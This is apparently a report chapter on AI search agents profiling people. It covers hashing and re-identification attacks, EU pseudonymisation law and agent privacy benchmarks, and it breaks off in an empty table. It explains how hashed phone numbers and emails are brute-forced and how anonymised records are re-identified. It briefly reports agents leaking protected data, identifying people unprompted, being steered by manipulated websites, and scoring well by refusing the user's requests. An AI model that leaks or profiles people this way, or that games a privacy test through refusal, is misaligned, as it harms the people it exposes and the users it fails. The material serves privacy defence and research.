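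It is uncertain whether people will react the same way to profiling by employers, neighbours and former partners. They may worry less about a neighbour than about the National Security Agency, or they may worry more because the neighbour is more likely to be interested in them. Self-censorship is also difficult to measure, because researchers can count visits to a page but not the forum posts that people decided against writing. Some self-censorship may be welcome, for example if it makes people hesitate before posting abuse under a pseudonym.

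### Who bears the most risk

People fleeing an abusive partner are probably in the most danger from exposure. The searcher knows their old usernames, their relatives, their hobbies and how they write, which makes a far better seed than a name and an employer. The searcher needs only one correct fact, the new address, and can tolerate many wrong ones. The searcher can also try again every month. If each search had a 5% chance of finding the new address, and the chances were independent, the probability of finding it within two years would be

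$$1 - 0.95^{24} \approx 71\%.$$

The 5% figure is invented, and real searches a month apart would mostly return the same pages. But an abuser can search again with almost no effort, while a survivor has to keep her address off every page indefinitely, including a new employer's staff list and her child's football results. The volunteers in the published tests were not hiding from anyone, so we can't tell from those tests how well such precautions work.

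Dissidents face organised opponents. Citizen Lab (2025), a research group at the University of Toronto, documented a harassment and doxing campaign against Thailand's pro-democracy movement that had run since at least August 2020. The campaign began before capable agents existed, so this kind of harm does not require them, but agents reduce the labour involved. This matters most for minor activists, whom officers would not previously have spent time profiling. Governments can also use a dossier on an exile to identify and threaten relatives still at home.

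Wrongly listing someone as an undocumented immigrant can be almost as dangerous as listing them correctly. A citizen on such a list may have to prove their status to an officer who already doubts it. A person who is undocumented can't safely complain about being listed, since a complaint would confirm their status and supply an address. This is one reason to expect few recorded harms among undocumented people, even if many occur.

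In every group, the risk depends partly on how common a person's name is. Someone whose name is unique in the country has almost no practical obscurity, because one search returns pages that are nearly all about them. Their profile will be long and mostly correct, and a rare surname also leads searchers to their parents and children. Someone named David Smith is hard for a stranger to find, but a profile of him is more likely to mix in facts about other David Smiths.

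A common name also protects a man called David Smith least from the people most likely to hurt him. An agent can quite easily separate him from the other David Smiths if it is given his birthday, his mother's name and where he went to school. A former partner knows these details, while a landlord's software may have only his name.

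## Hashing identifiers: what it protects and what it leaves exposed

A company that profiles many people can store codes instead of their email addresses, phone numbers and profile URLs. The code is usually a hash, a fixed-length string that a public function computes from an input. SHA-256, one of the most widely used hash functions, turns an input of any length into 256 bits. The same input always gives the same hash. Changing one letter of the input changes about half of the bits, so similar inputs have hashes that look unrelated. Nobody knows a practical way to run the function backwards.

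Hashing lets a system recognise an identifier it has seen before without storing the original. This works best for identifiers that rarely change and that few people share.

### Deduplicating two records by email

None of the five pages about Dana Whitlock gives an email address, so suppose a recruitment agency's agent finds two more pages that do.

| | Conference programme | Physiotherapy directory |
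| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | Dana Whitlock | D. M. Whitlock |
| Email | dana.whitlock@clinic.example | dana.whitlock@clinic.example |
| Other detail | Spoke about knee injuries | Licensed since 2009 |

When the agent reads the programme, the agency's software hashes the email address, gets a code beginning 7be1 (invented here), saves it beside the detail about the talk, and discards the address. A week later it hashes the address in the directory and gets the same code, so it merges the two entries into one record containing the code, the talk and the licence date. An employee who browses the database can't see Dana's email address, and a thief can't immediately send her a phishing message.

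Two different email addresses will practically never have the same SHA-256 hash, so a matching hash shows that two pages gave the same address. The pages may still describe different people, because people share addresses. If the clinic listed its reception desk's address for all its staff, the software would merge all its physiotherapists into one person. The software has to filter out shared addresses before hashing, because a hash doesn't show whether the original began with "dana" or "reception".

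### Testing every phone number

An attacker can hash one possible input after another until a result matches the stored code, without having to reverse the function. There are at most 10 billion ten-digit phone numbers, so someone who can compute 10 billion hashes a second can test them all in one second.

Ordinary hardware is already faster than that. In 2022 the password-cracking specialist Sam Croley measured about 22 billion SHA-256 hashes a second on a single Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card sold mainly for gaming. If $N$ is the number of possible inputs and $R$ the number of hashes per second, testing them all takes $N/R$ seconds. At Croley's rate, that gives:

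| Input | Possible values | Time to test them all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US Social Security number | At most 1 billion | 0.05 seconds |
| Ten-digit phone number | At most 10 billion | 0.45 seconds |
| Random 128-bit key | $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ | About $5 \times 10^{20}$ years |

A longer hash would not help, because the attacker is guessing the phone number, not the hash. One pass through all possible phone numbers is enough to recover every number in a stolen database, however large. The attacker could also compute the hashes in advance. A table of all 10 billion would take up about 320 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap hard drive.

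In 2014 New York City released records of about 173 million taxi trips, with drivers' licence numbers and taxi numbers hashed. The software developer Vijay Pandurangan noticed that there were only some 20 million possible numbers, hashed them all, and recovered the originals within hours. Anyone could then work out what a particular driver had earned. In 2021 Christoph Hagen, Christian Weinert and colleagues showed that an attacker could recover a mobile number from its hash within milliseconds.

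### Guessing names and email addresses

Email addresses can be much longer than phone numbers, but they are still guessable because people rarely choose them at random. Combining 5,000 first names, 100,000 surnames, 20 common patterns such as "first.last" and 20 popular providers gives 200 billion addresses, which the same graphics card could test in about nine seconds. An attacker can also start from leaked addresses, such as a collection of about 773 million that circulated in 2019. Names are even easier to guess, since many countries publish lists of common ones, and the addresses of social media profiles are public by design.

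Hashing protects a long random password reasonably well because only its owner knows it. But people give their email addresses to shops, colleagues and clubs, so a recipient of a hashed address may already have the original on file and can identify it by hashing the addresses they hold and looking for a match. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that this happened when BetterHelp, an online counselling service, sent hashed email addresses to Facebook. According to the FTC passage quoted in Minimize Regret's *No, Hashing Still Doesn’t Make Your Data Anonymous* (2024), BetterHelp knew that Facebook would match the hashes to its users, and Facebook allegedly learned who was seeking counselling and used this to target advertisements.

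Checking for one known person is even easier. A former partner who knows Dana's email address can hash it once and search a leaked database for the result. Agents extend this attack to strangers because they are good at finding work email addresses, as tests by Kim and colleagues showed.

### Salts and keys

One way to make guessing harder is to add a random value, called a salt, to each input before hashing. If every record has its own salt, the codes for Dana's email address in the programme and directory records no longer match.

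Random salts were designed for passwords. When someone logs in, the site looks up that person's salt and uses it to check one password. A system looking for duplicate addresses has no way to look up the right salt, so it has to hash the new address with every stored salt. That is feasible for a modest database, but only while the system has the new address in readable form. Two organisations that hold only salted codes can't compare them.

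Salts are not usually secret, and a thief who steals the hashes will probably get the salts too. The thief then has to search separately for each record. At 0.45 seconds per phone number, a million records would take about five days, but finding only Dana's number would still take less than half a second.

One shared salt for the whole database makes deduplication work again and makes tables computed in advance useless. But the salt is often written into the software, and a thief who finds it can recover every phone number in one pass.

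A keyed hash, or message authentication code, combines the input with a long random key that the system keeps secret. Stibbe's *Key takeaways and insights from the EDPB Pseudonymisation Guidelines* explains that this is a stronger way of replacing identifiers than a simple hash. Without the key, an attacker can't check whether a guessed identifier is right.

| Method | Who can recover a phone number from its code | Who can match two records by their codes | Can the system deduplicate new records? |
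| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain hash | Anyone with the code | Anyone with both records | Yes |
| Random salt for each record | Anyone with the code and its salt | Nobody, by comparing codes alone | Only by trying every stored salt |
| Shared salt | Anyone with the code and the salt | Anyone with both records | Yes |
| Keyed hash, key guarded | Whoever controls the key | Anyone with both records | Yes |
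| Keyed hash, key destroyed | Nobody, by guessing phone numbers | Anyone with both records | No |

The key needs to be kept where neither a thief nor the agent can easily reach it. If an agent can ask the hashing software for the code of any number, a user could have it submit guesses without seeing the key. Limiting the rate of requests helps. At ten per second, testing 10 billion phone numbers would take about 32 years, but testing one known number would still take a fraction of a second. A guarded key also offers no protection against the company, or against a government that can order the company to use it.

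Destroying the key ends these attacks, but the codes already in the database stay the same, so anyone can still see which records belong to the same person. The other details in those records may reveal who that person is.

Some hash functions, such as Argon2, are deliberately slow. If one machine could test only 1,000 phone numbers a second, it would need about 116 days to test them all, though a thousand machines would need less than three hours. Slow hashing is useful against a thief who wants everyone's number, but it doesn't stop a former partner from checking a single number they already know.

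### Any code that deduplicates can also track

To merge Dana's two records, the system needs both to have the same code. Anyone else who holds both records can then see that they describe the same person, even without learning her name. No hash function can allow the merge while preventing this, because both rely on seeing that the two codes are equal.

JD Supra's *Hashing Doesn't Mean De-Identifying* also summarises the FTC's warning that a hash is a persistent identifier that can follow a person or device over time. For example, the retail analytics company Nomi tracked phones moving through shops in 2013 by hashing each phone's hardware address. The tracking worked whether or not anyone reversed a hash, and Nomi collected data on about nine million devices in nine months. The FTC's case against Nomi concerned a false promise that shoppers could opt out in stores.

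Gravatar, a service that shows the same profile picture on many websites, long included an unsalted hash of the user's email address in the picture's URL, where anyone could read it. If somebody used the same email address to comment under their own name on one site and a pseudonym on another, an agent could connect the accounts by finding the same hash on both pages. In 2013 the security researcher Dominique Bongard recovered from such hashes about 45% of the email addresses behind the accounts on a French political forum.

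A company can limit tracking by limiting where and for how long a code stays the same. If it uses a separate key for each customer, a recruiter's code for Dana won't match a landlord's. If it changes the key every month, nobody, including the company, can connect her March and April records by their codes, so the company will create a second record for her in April. It has to decide how long it needs to recognise people, and if a month is enough, it should accept some duplicates.

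### Changed spellings

Hashes match only if the inputs are exactly the same. "+1 212 555 0147" and "(212) 555-0147" are the same phone number, but their hashes look unrelated. Systems therefore normalise identifiers, or put them in a standard form, before hashing them, for example by removing spaces and punctuation, converting letters to lower case and adding a country code.

Normalising addresses too aggressively causes false merges. Gmail ignores dots before the @ sign, so "d.whitlock" and "dwhitlock" reach the same inbox, but other providers may give those addresses to different people. Organisations that want to compare codes also have to follow exactly the same rules. If one discovers a mistake in its rules after discarding the original addresses, it can't recompute the codes or fix the resulting duplicates unless it collects the addresses again.

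Names are harder because no simple rule turns a maiden name into a married one or reliably corrects a typing error. Some systems hash a code for how the name sounds. Soundex, the best-known scheme, gives "Whitlock" and "Whitlok" the same code, but it also does this for "Robert" and "Rupert".

A keyed hash of a surname also shows how common the name is. Smith is the most common surname in the United States, so an attacker without the key can infer that the most frequent code in a large list of hashed American surnames is probably Smith. Dana's rarer surname would be harder to identify by frequency alone, but the attacker could combine frequency with other fields.

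### Approximate matching with Bloom filters

In 2009 Rainer Schnell, Tobias Bachteler and Jörg Reiher proposed a code that could tolerate small spelling changes. It uses a Bloom filter, a row of bits that all start at zero. The method adds a marker to each end of a name and splits it into overlapping pairs of characters. "Whitlock" gives nine pairs and "Whitlok" gives eight, and they share seven. For each pair, keyed hashes select, say, ten positions in a row of 1,000, and the software sets those bits to one.

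Names that share letter pairs therefore have many of the same bits set. The usual measure of similarity is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared elements divided by the total number in both sets. For these two spellings it is

$$\frac{2 \times 7}{9 + 8} \approx 0.82.$$

The score for "Whitlock" and "Smith", which share only the letter pair "it", is about 0.13. Comparing the bits gives roughly the same scores, so two hospitals could match the misspelt name without exchanging it.

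This similarity also helps attackers, who can guess that the most common filters represent the most common surnames. If every name containing "th" has the same ten bits set, those bits probably represent "th". Attackers can use the letter pairs learned from common names to reconstruct rarer ones. In 2011, Mehmet Kuzu and colleagues demonstrated a frequency-based attack using public voter records, but also found settings that resisted it without making matching much worse. In 2017, Peter Christen and colleagues published an attack that didn't require knowing the settings.

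Researchers have since proposed defences such as adding random errors to the filters. These usually make matching less accurate, and they may not address the basic weakness. Anushka Vidanage and colleagues showed in 2020 that an attacker can compare the pattern of similarities among encoded records with the pattern among known names. If "Smith" resembles "Smyth" and few other names, its code will resemble few other codes. Any method that preserves similarity well enough for good matching gives an attacker some such information.

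### Private set intersection

Private set intersection is a safer way to find people who appear in two databases. It lets two organisations learn which entries they have in common and, ideally, nothing else about each other's lists except their size. In one version, each organisation has a secret number, $a$ for one and $b$ for the other. They turn an identifier $x$ into a mathematical value $H(x)$, and each raises it to the power of its own secret number. After exchanging the results, each applies its number to what the other sent. Because

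$$(H(x)^a)^b = (H(x)^b)^a,$$

the same identifier gives the same final value on both sides. The calculation takes place in a mathematical system where recovering $a$ or $b$ is impractical, so neither organisation can test guesses against the other's values by itself.

An organisation can still cheat by adding guesses to its own list. If an employer enters every employee and a multiple sclerosis clinic enters its patients, the result may reveal which employees are ill, even though the protocol worked correctly. Limiting the length of each list helps prevent mass guessing but doesn't stop an organisation from checking a single name.

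The method is also of little use to a search agent. It works only if both organisations take part, and the marathon organiser and the local newspaper have already published their pages in readable text.

### The parts of a profile that hashing leaves readable

After the recruitment agency hashes Dana's email address, its record of her might look like this:

| Item | What the agency stores |
| --- | --- |
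| Email address | 7be1… |
| Details | Physiotherapist, her town, daughter aged 7, marathon in 4:07 |
| Source | Link to the clinic's staff page |
| Written profile | "Dana Whitlock is a physiotherapist who…" |

The agency has hidden only the email address. The source link still leads to Dana's name and portrait. Deleting the link would make her harder to find, but it would also make it harder to check whether the agent had merged two people's records.

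Even if the agency also removed her name from the profile, the remaining details together could still identify her. An agent could search for them, much as agents have identified people from redacted interviews. A quotation is even more revealing, because a search engine can often find the page that contains the exact words.

Hashing also comes late. The model has usually read the whole page by the time the software replaces the address, and the provider may have a copy in its logs. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, published a draft of its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*. The guidelines treat collection itself as processing under the GDPR, and list replacing identifiers among the measures to take after collection. They cover collecting web pages to train AI, not search agents, but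 an agent that fetches Dana's page has collected her data in the same sense.

Hashing the name in a finished profile achieves almost nothing when the person who asked for the profile supplied that name. Hashing helps more in the agency's stored files, where a thief or a curious employee might otherwise read thousands of addresses. It can also help the agency honour requests to be left alone. A keyed hash of Dana's email address would let the agency recognise and skip her directory entry without keeping the address on a list. It wouldn't help the agency recognise the staff page or the forum post, since neither contains her email address.

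### The American position on hashed data

The FTC's *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous* (2024), a post by the agency's technology staff, rejects companies' frequent claim that hashing makes data anonymous. It says hashes "can still be used to identify users" and that companies should not treat hashed data as anonymous or claim that it is (quoted in DLA Piper's *FTC reiterates that hashed and pseudonymized data is still identifiable data*, 2024).

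The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so a recruitment agency that stored hashed email addresses while telling people it kept only anonymous data would be taking a legal risk. An agency that made no such claim would be harder to challenge for deception, though it could still face a case over what it did with the data. The post is not a new law and doesn't forbid hashing.

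### Pseudonymised and anonymous data in Europe

European law distinguishes pseudonymised data, which someone can tie to a person using further information, from anonymous data, which nobody relevant can realistically tie to a person. Pseudonymised data normally remains personal data, so a company holding it is still subject to the GDPR, which does not cover anonymous data.

In its draft guidelines of January 2025, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) said that data remain personal if someone could use additional information to attribute them to an individual, according to SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities* (2025). EDPB (2025) gives a lookup table and a secret key as examples of this information. A recruitment agency that holds the key to its codes can therefore identify the people in its database. PPC Land's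 *European data regulators release updated pseudonymisation guidelines for 2025* reports that people also keep their rights to see and move their data unless the company shows that it can't identify them. The Board had not finalised these guidelines by February 2026, when it put them on its work programme for the next two years.

In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice decided a case about whether coded data are personal for everyone who receives them. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular collapsed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, collected comments about compensation from former shareholders and creditors. It passed some of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte, with codes in place of names. The SRB kept the information linking the codes to names, and had not told the people who commented that Deloitte would receive their comments.

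Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) reports three main findings. A personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it. Coded data are not always personal data for the recipient. But the duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects their data, so the SRB could not avoid it by arguing that the recipient, Deloitte, could not identify anyone.

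The same database can therefore be personal data for the agency that holds the key and anonymous for a firm that receives a copy. MLex reports that the Board's chair, Anu Talus, called the earlier approach "absolute" and the new one "more relative". The new approach could give companies a reason to share data in a less identifying form. It also makes the law harder to apply, because someone has to work out what each recipient can discover.

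The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft that was open for comment until 30 October, defines identifying someone as distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. This doesn't require a name. In one example, websites send an advertising company a code derived from each visitor's device, and the company uses the codes to follow people across sites and choose which advertisements they see. The Board concludes that the company has identified these people, although it never receives a name, email address or internet address.

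A person is identifiable if someone could identify them by means "reasonably likely to be used". Following the Court, the draft excludes means that are impossible, that the law effectively prevents, or that take disproportionate time, cost and labour. It includes web searches and techniques that a recipient could easily hire someone to carry out. A contractual promise not to identify anyone is not enough by itself.

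Search agents make this test much harder to pass. A recipient who would once have needed days of research to put a name to a coded record might now use an agent to do it for a few dollars, as in the tests by Lermen and colleagues. The draft notes that better technology and more available information tend to make re-identification more likely over time. If the likelihood is no longer insignificant, data that were anonymous become personal again. Companies that judged their coded records anonymous several years ago may therefore have to reassess them, even if the records haven't changed.

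The Board proposes three tests for anonymity. The data should not contain a unique combination of details about one person, be linkable to other data about them, or support a specific, meaningful inference about them. Data that fails a test needs further analysis but isn't automatically personal. Dana's coded record would very probably fail all three, because it contains a rare combination of details, matches the marathon results, and leads to the forum post about her diagnosis.

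### The proposed change to the definition

The European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for one organisation merely because another could identify the person. The Commission would also have gained the power to set criteria for when pseudonymised data stop being personal. Supporters could argue that the first change only wrote the Court's ruling into law. The EU's data protection supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the proposal "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

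The Board and the supervisor objected to defining personal data by what it is not, and to letting the Commission decide when the law stops covering pseudonymised data, according to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*.

The member states sided with them on 21 October 2026, when the Council, which represents their governments, agreed to keep the existing definition and add rules on pseudonymisation. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the Board would give technical and legal advice so that organisations apply these methods consistently. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, argued that the Council was giving more power of interpretation to the regulators whose strict readings had made reform necessary. The criticism has some force, because companies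 would depend on Board guidance that could change more easily than legislation. But the Court of Justice would still have the final say on what the law means.

The Council can't change the GDPR alone. According to Rudl, the European Parliament was expected to agree on its position in February 2027, and the two would then have to negotiate a common text. For now, the existing definition applies, as interpreted by the Court. Dana's coded record would probably be personal data even under the Commission's version, because any recipient with a search agent could identify her. The Commission's change would have mattered more for a bare list of keyed codes, because a recipient without the key would have nothing to search for.

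## Data minimisation: limiting what is collected, kept and passed on

Data minimisation means collecting, keeping and passing on only the personal data needed for a stated purpose. The recruitment agency that hashed Dana Whitlock's email address still held her marathon time and her daughter's age in readable form, although it had no use for either. If the agency had practised data minimisation, it would not have held either detail or needed to protect it.

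Article 5 of the GDPR legally requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose of the processing. It also requires an organisation to specify that purpose and not to keep data that identify people for longer than the purpose requires. Much of what the organisation may collect and keep therefore depends on how it words the purpose. "Research local physiotherapists" could be used to justify collecting almost anything about Dana, whereas "find a speaker on running injuries" gives no reason to collect her age band.

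An agent can help narrow a vague purpose by asking questions before it searches. *An Interactive Agent for Requirement-Driven Candidate Sourcing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes TalentScout, a recruiting agent that asks up to four questions about, for example, location, role and experience. The researchers tested the approach on 40 requests, hiding half of the requirements in each. When a simulated user answered the questions, it recovered 67.5% of the hidden requirements, compared with 13.8% from the request alone. The questions are meant to produce better candidates, but a precise request also gives an agent less reason to read about unsuitable people.

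### Reading, extracting, storing and sending

An agent handles personal data when it reads a page, extracts facts from it, stores them, and shows or sends them to someone. Each step needs its own limit, because a limit on one step does not restrict the steps before it.

| Step | A limit for an agent looking up Dana | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading | Open the staff page but not the health forum | The staff page has details the task doesn't need |
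| Extracting | Take her specialism but not her working days | The whole page may stay in a log |
| Storing | Delete her record after three months | Someone misuses it in the meantime |
| Sending | Leave her diagnosis out of the answer | The diagnosis stays in the agent's files |

People often confuse limiting what an agent passes on with limiting what it collects or keeps. An agent that leaves Dana's diagnosis out of its answer may still have read or stored it.

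*PrivacySkills* (2026) separately tests what an agent reads. Each of its 55 tasks offers the agent three ways to get the same piece of information, one of which also exposes unrelated personal data. In one example all three lead to the same booking, so checking only the result would not show which one the agent used. *PrivacySkills* recommends stating each source's sensitivity in the instructions for using it.

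Blocking a source is safer than asking the agent to avoid it. *GapLeak* (2026) describes attacks in which manipulated websites led agents to disclose private material. Telling the agents to use only what the task needed reduced these disclosures but didn't stop them, and the agents completed fewer tasks. An organiser who doesn't want an agent reading patients' forums should therefore block those sites in the software that fetches pages.

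A limit on what agents extract has to cover facts they deduce as well as facts they copy, because agents sometimes identify people during harmless tasks without being asked. When Ko and colleagues added privacy instructions in one test of this behaviour, the share of cases in which Claude 4.5 identified someone fell from 77% to 7%, while its task completion fell from 97% to 92%.

Agents also pass on too much information. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) examined tool calls, the requests that an agent sends to other software. Agents copied protected fields into these requests in 60 of 120 sessions, and the leaking sessions exposed an average of 3.25 protected fields each.

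### A search for a conference speaker

Suppose a conference organiser asks an agent to find a physiotherapist to speak about running injuries. The organiser could allow only these fields:

| Field | Why the organiser needs it | Dana's entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | To address the invitation | Dana Whitlock |
| Job and employer | To check that she practises | Physiotherapist at the clinic |
| Specialism | To match her to the topic | Running injuries |
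| Past talks | To judge her experience | Knee injuries |
| Work email | To invite her | dana.whitlock@clinic.example |
| Source and date for each entry | To correct mistakes | Staff page and an earlier conference programme, 3 March |
| Expiry date | To trigger deletion | 1 June |

A list of allowed fields is safer than a list of banned ones because nobody can foresee every harmful detail. A ban on health data wouldn't stop the agent from recording that someone lives two minutes from a playground. The database software should enforce the list by rejecting any other field the agent tries to save.

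Text fields are the weak point, since a "specialism" field would accept "running injuries; has multiple sclerosis". The software can restrict that field to a fixed set of topics and check the other text fields for the GDPR's special categories of data, which include health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. A person should probably decide whether to include a past talk called "Running with multiple sclerosis", because it is relevant experience but may also reveal the speaker's health.

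The agent should discard the text of each page after extraction, because saved pages would contain everything the field list excluded. However, raw pages help people trace errors, which is why Lin and colleagues keep them, so the organiser could keep the pages for a few days while checking the shortlist and then delete them.

An expiry date limits how much a thief can steal. If an organisation adds $\lambda$ records a week and keeps each for $T$ weeks, it holds about

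$$N = \lambda T$$

records at any time. A recruiter who profiles 200 people a week and deletes each record after 13 weeks holds 2,600. One who has deleted nothing for five years holds 52,000, most of them about people who applied for jobs that closed long ago.

One reason to record sources is that the GDPR requires organisations to notify people whose data they got from somewhere else, and the notice must name the source. An organisation that uses the data to contact someone must give this notice no later than its first message. The organiser can include it in the invitation, and Dana can then point out that the programme lists an old employer. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) recommends linking each claim about a candidate to the passage it came from and marking it as supported, contradicted or unknown. The "unknown" label makes an organiser less likely to treat a missing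 list of talks as proof that Dana has never given a talk.

The number of people matters as well as the number of fields. TalentScout returned an average of 49.9 candidates per request. He and colleagues defend long lists, arguing that a recruiter can easily remove unsuitable people but can't recover someone the search missed. That is reasonable for a recruiter with many jobs to fill, but an organiser with one free speaking slot would hold records on about 49 people who won't be chosen.

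### Links that restore deleted fields

The organiser's record, like the recruitment agency's, links to details that it leaves out. This hardly matters here, because the clinic published its staff page for strangers to see. A link to a personal page can reveal far more. *VIKI* (2025) examined 625,000 popular authors on the code-sharing site GitHub and found about 6,500 whose profiles link to both their LinkedIn and X accounts. If a recruiter deletes such a person's career history and political opinions but keeps the GitHub link, anyone with the record can find either in two clicks. The web address alone can also reveal a deleted fact, for example if it contains the words "multiple-sclerosis-donors".

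The organiser needs some links to check disputed entries, but it is best to keep only those that support a field still in the record, which excludes links to the marathon results. The organiser can also store the links separately from the profiles, open them only to handle corrections, and delete them on the same date as the profiles.

### Removing the name

Suppose the organiser also wants to give a sponsor a table of candidates without their names. Dana's row says that she is a physiotherapist in her town and has run a marathon. The town has 40,000 people, including 60 physiotherapists and 400 marathon runners. If running marathons has nothing to do with being a physiotherapist, the expected number of people who do both is

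$$40{,}000 \times \frac{60}{40{,}000} \times \frac{400}{40{,}000} = 0.6.$$

The row shows that at least one of the 60 physiotherapists runs marathons. Each of the other 59 has about a 1% chance of running them too, so there is a 55% chance that Dana is the only one. This assumes that physiotherapists are no more likely than other people to run marathons, which is doubtful, since someone who treats runners may well run. But even if one physiotherapist in ten ran marathons, an agent would have only six people to check.

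The organiser could replace "physiotherapist" with "health worker" and leave out the marathon. Dana's description would then fit all 2,000 health workers in the town. If the marathon stayed in, the description would fit only about 20 of them.

Pierangela Samarati and Latanya Sweeney turned this idea into a standard called k-anonymity in 1998. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifiers in it appears in at least $k$ records. The definition counts only records in the table, so if Dana is the only health worker from her town among the organiser's 30 candidates, $k$ is 1, despite the 2,000 people outside the table. A colleague who knows that Dana was a candidate can find her row, whereas a stranger who doesn't know this still has 2,000 people to consider.

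Even a large $k$ can fail to protect a secret. If 20 rows look alike and all 20 people have multiple sclerosis, anyone who knows that Dana is among them learns her diagnosis. Ashwin Machanavajjhala and colleagues pointed this out in 2006 and proposed requiring a variety of sensitive values within each group. Combining two tables can also remove the protection that each provides alone. If each one hides Dana in a different group of 20, she may be the only person in both groups.

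The most serious weakness of k-anonymity here is that someone must decide in advance which details an attacker could look up. An agent with web search can find a finishing time, a child's age or the title of a talk, and making all of these less precise would leave little information in the table. An organiser also can't invite a speaker identified only as "a health worker", so k-anonymity is better suited to shared statistics than to a shortlist.

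Ordinary writing is even harder to protect. Ko and colleagues took 30 ChatGPT conversations, masked names, email addresses and file paths, and gave them to an agent with web access. The agent used location and affiliation to define a broad group, then narrowed it by job, research topic and publications. It then matched dates in the conversations to public career histories and correctly named one person. The researchers could confirm this because the conversations came from a group of at most 12 people. For most of the other conversations, the agent only narrowed the search to a broad group.

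A public programme listing Dana's appearance at the conference could itself help someone identify her elsewhere. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026) used public conference and festival programmes to find named people whose location on particular dates was known. The researchers added details such as jobs, languages and hobbies, then looked for those people in a set of anonymised search records.

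### Copies outside the main database

Deleting Dana's record from the organiser's database may leave her data in several other places.

| Place | What may remain there | A suitable limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Context, the text the model is working from | Whole pages, including the forum post | A new session for each candidate |
| Logs of the agent's steps | Prompts, screenshots and page addresses | Deletion after a few days |
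| Long-term memory, notes kept between sessions | A sentence about her diagnosis | The same allowed-field list |
| Cache, saved copies that avoid a second download | Pages that their owners have since removed | The same expiry date as the record |
| Search provider's records | Her name beside the words the agent searched for | Fewer and less specific queries |

Developers use logs to fix faults and may overlook the personal data in them. The recorded runs in *ClawBench* (2026), a test of agents on everyday websites, may include screenshots, interaction logs, details of web requests and the agent's own text. *ClawBench* uses invented user profiles, but an organiser's logs would contain data about real candidates.

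An agent's long-term memory can carry facts from one purpose to another. If the agent notes Dana's diagnosis during the speaker search, it may mention it a year later when the same user asks whom the clinic should promote. Cached copies can also remain after a person withdraws the original. Chen and colleagues found AI tools still showing profiles after people had deleted the original posts. They reported this to the platforms concerned, and only one indicated that it intended to act.

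The organiser loses control of a search query as soon as the agent sends it. An agent checking whether "tapering_again" is Dana might search for "Dana Whitlock multiple sclerosis". The search provider would then have her name and the diagnosis together, although no public page links them.

Several harmless-looking queries can reveal just as much. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,001 research tasks, most of which require an agent to combine a company's private documents with web searches. A second model tried to work out private facts from the web queries alone. Telling agents to protect privacy helped some models but not others, and training an agent only to get better answers made the leaks worse. Training a small model for both accuracy and privacy cut the share of tasks with a leak from 34.0% to 6.5% and raised accuracy from 48.7% to 58.1%. The facts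 were about companies, so the percentages may not hold for searches about people, but a search provider could combine queries about Dana in the same way.

### What PrivacyLens and AgentDAM measure

PrivacyLens and AgentDAM, two widely used tests of whether agents disclose more than a task needs, both focus on what an agent sends. *PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents 493 cases in which an agent has read a user's email, calendar or notes and must write a message. In one, John is looking for a new job and the agent is writing to John's manager. A language model judges whether a reader could infer any of the listed sensitive facts from the message. GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in 25.7% of cases even when instructed to protect privacy.

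In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) ran the same test on newer models and got leak rates of 39.8% for GPT-5.5 and 51.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This doesn't show that models have got worse, because a different model judged the messages and GPT-4's figure comes from a version with extra instructions.

Tamber and colleagues also found faults in PrivacyLens's list of sensitive items. In one case, a user asks the agent to send a fertility clinic the details it needs for a consultation, and PrivacyLens counts the partner's relevant medical history as a leak. An agent could therefore score well by failing to do what the user asked. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) explains that some researchers use an adjusted leakage rate that counts only helpful messages. This stops an agent from scoring well by refusing everything, but it doesn't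 correct the list.

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) gives agents 246 tasks on working copies of a shopping site, a discussion forum and a site for software projects. In each task, the agent receives a user's chats or emails but needs only part of them. An agent leaks information if, for example, it is asked to approve a colleague's code and also mentions in public that another colleague will be away. GPT-4o leaked information in 36% of tasks, and in 8.5% after the researchers added privacy instructions with examples.

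Most of that improvement came from forum posts. The number of tasks in which at least one of the tested models leaked fell from 162 to 73, a drop of 89, and forum posts accounted for 71 of those. Comments on software projects did not improve.

Zharmagambetov and colleagues also conclude that models' answers to questions about privacy overstate how well they protect it in practice. Their comparison appears to use the wrong scores for behaviour, because these match the task-completion scores in their main results. With the privacy scores from those results, the conclusion holds for GPT-4o, which scored 91.5% on the questions and 63.8% in action, but both Llama models scored higher in action than on the questions. Shao and colleagues found a similar gap between answers and actions, which supports the general conclusion.

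Yang, Lihinikaduarachchi and colleagues (2026) report the latest results on both tests in *Guardian Agent Flow*. Their system holds each outgoing message, lists what it must protect and what the task requires, rewrites the message if necessary, and checks the new version before sending it. In one case, a user wanted to tell their father about their day, and the agent's draft mentioned a court appearance. The first rewrite changed this to an "appointment scheduled for tomorrow". The check caught the remaining clue, and a second rewrite removed it.

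| Safeguard | PrivacyLens: leaked | PrivacyLens: helpful | AgentDAM: leaked | AgentDAM: task completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
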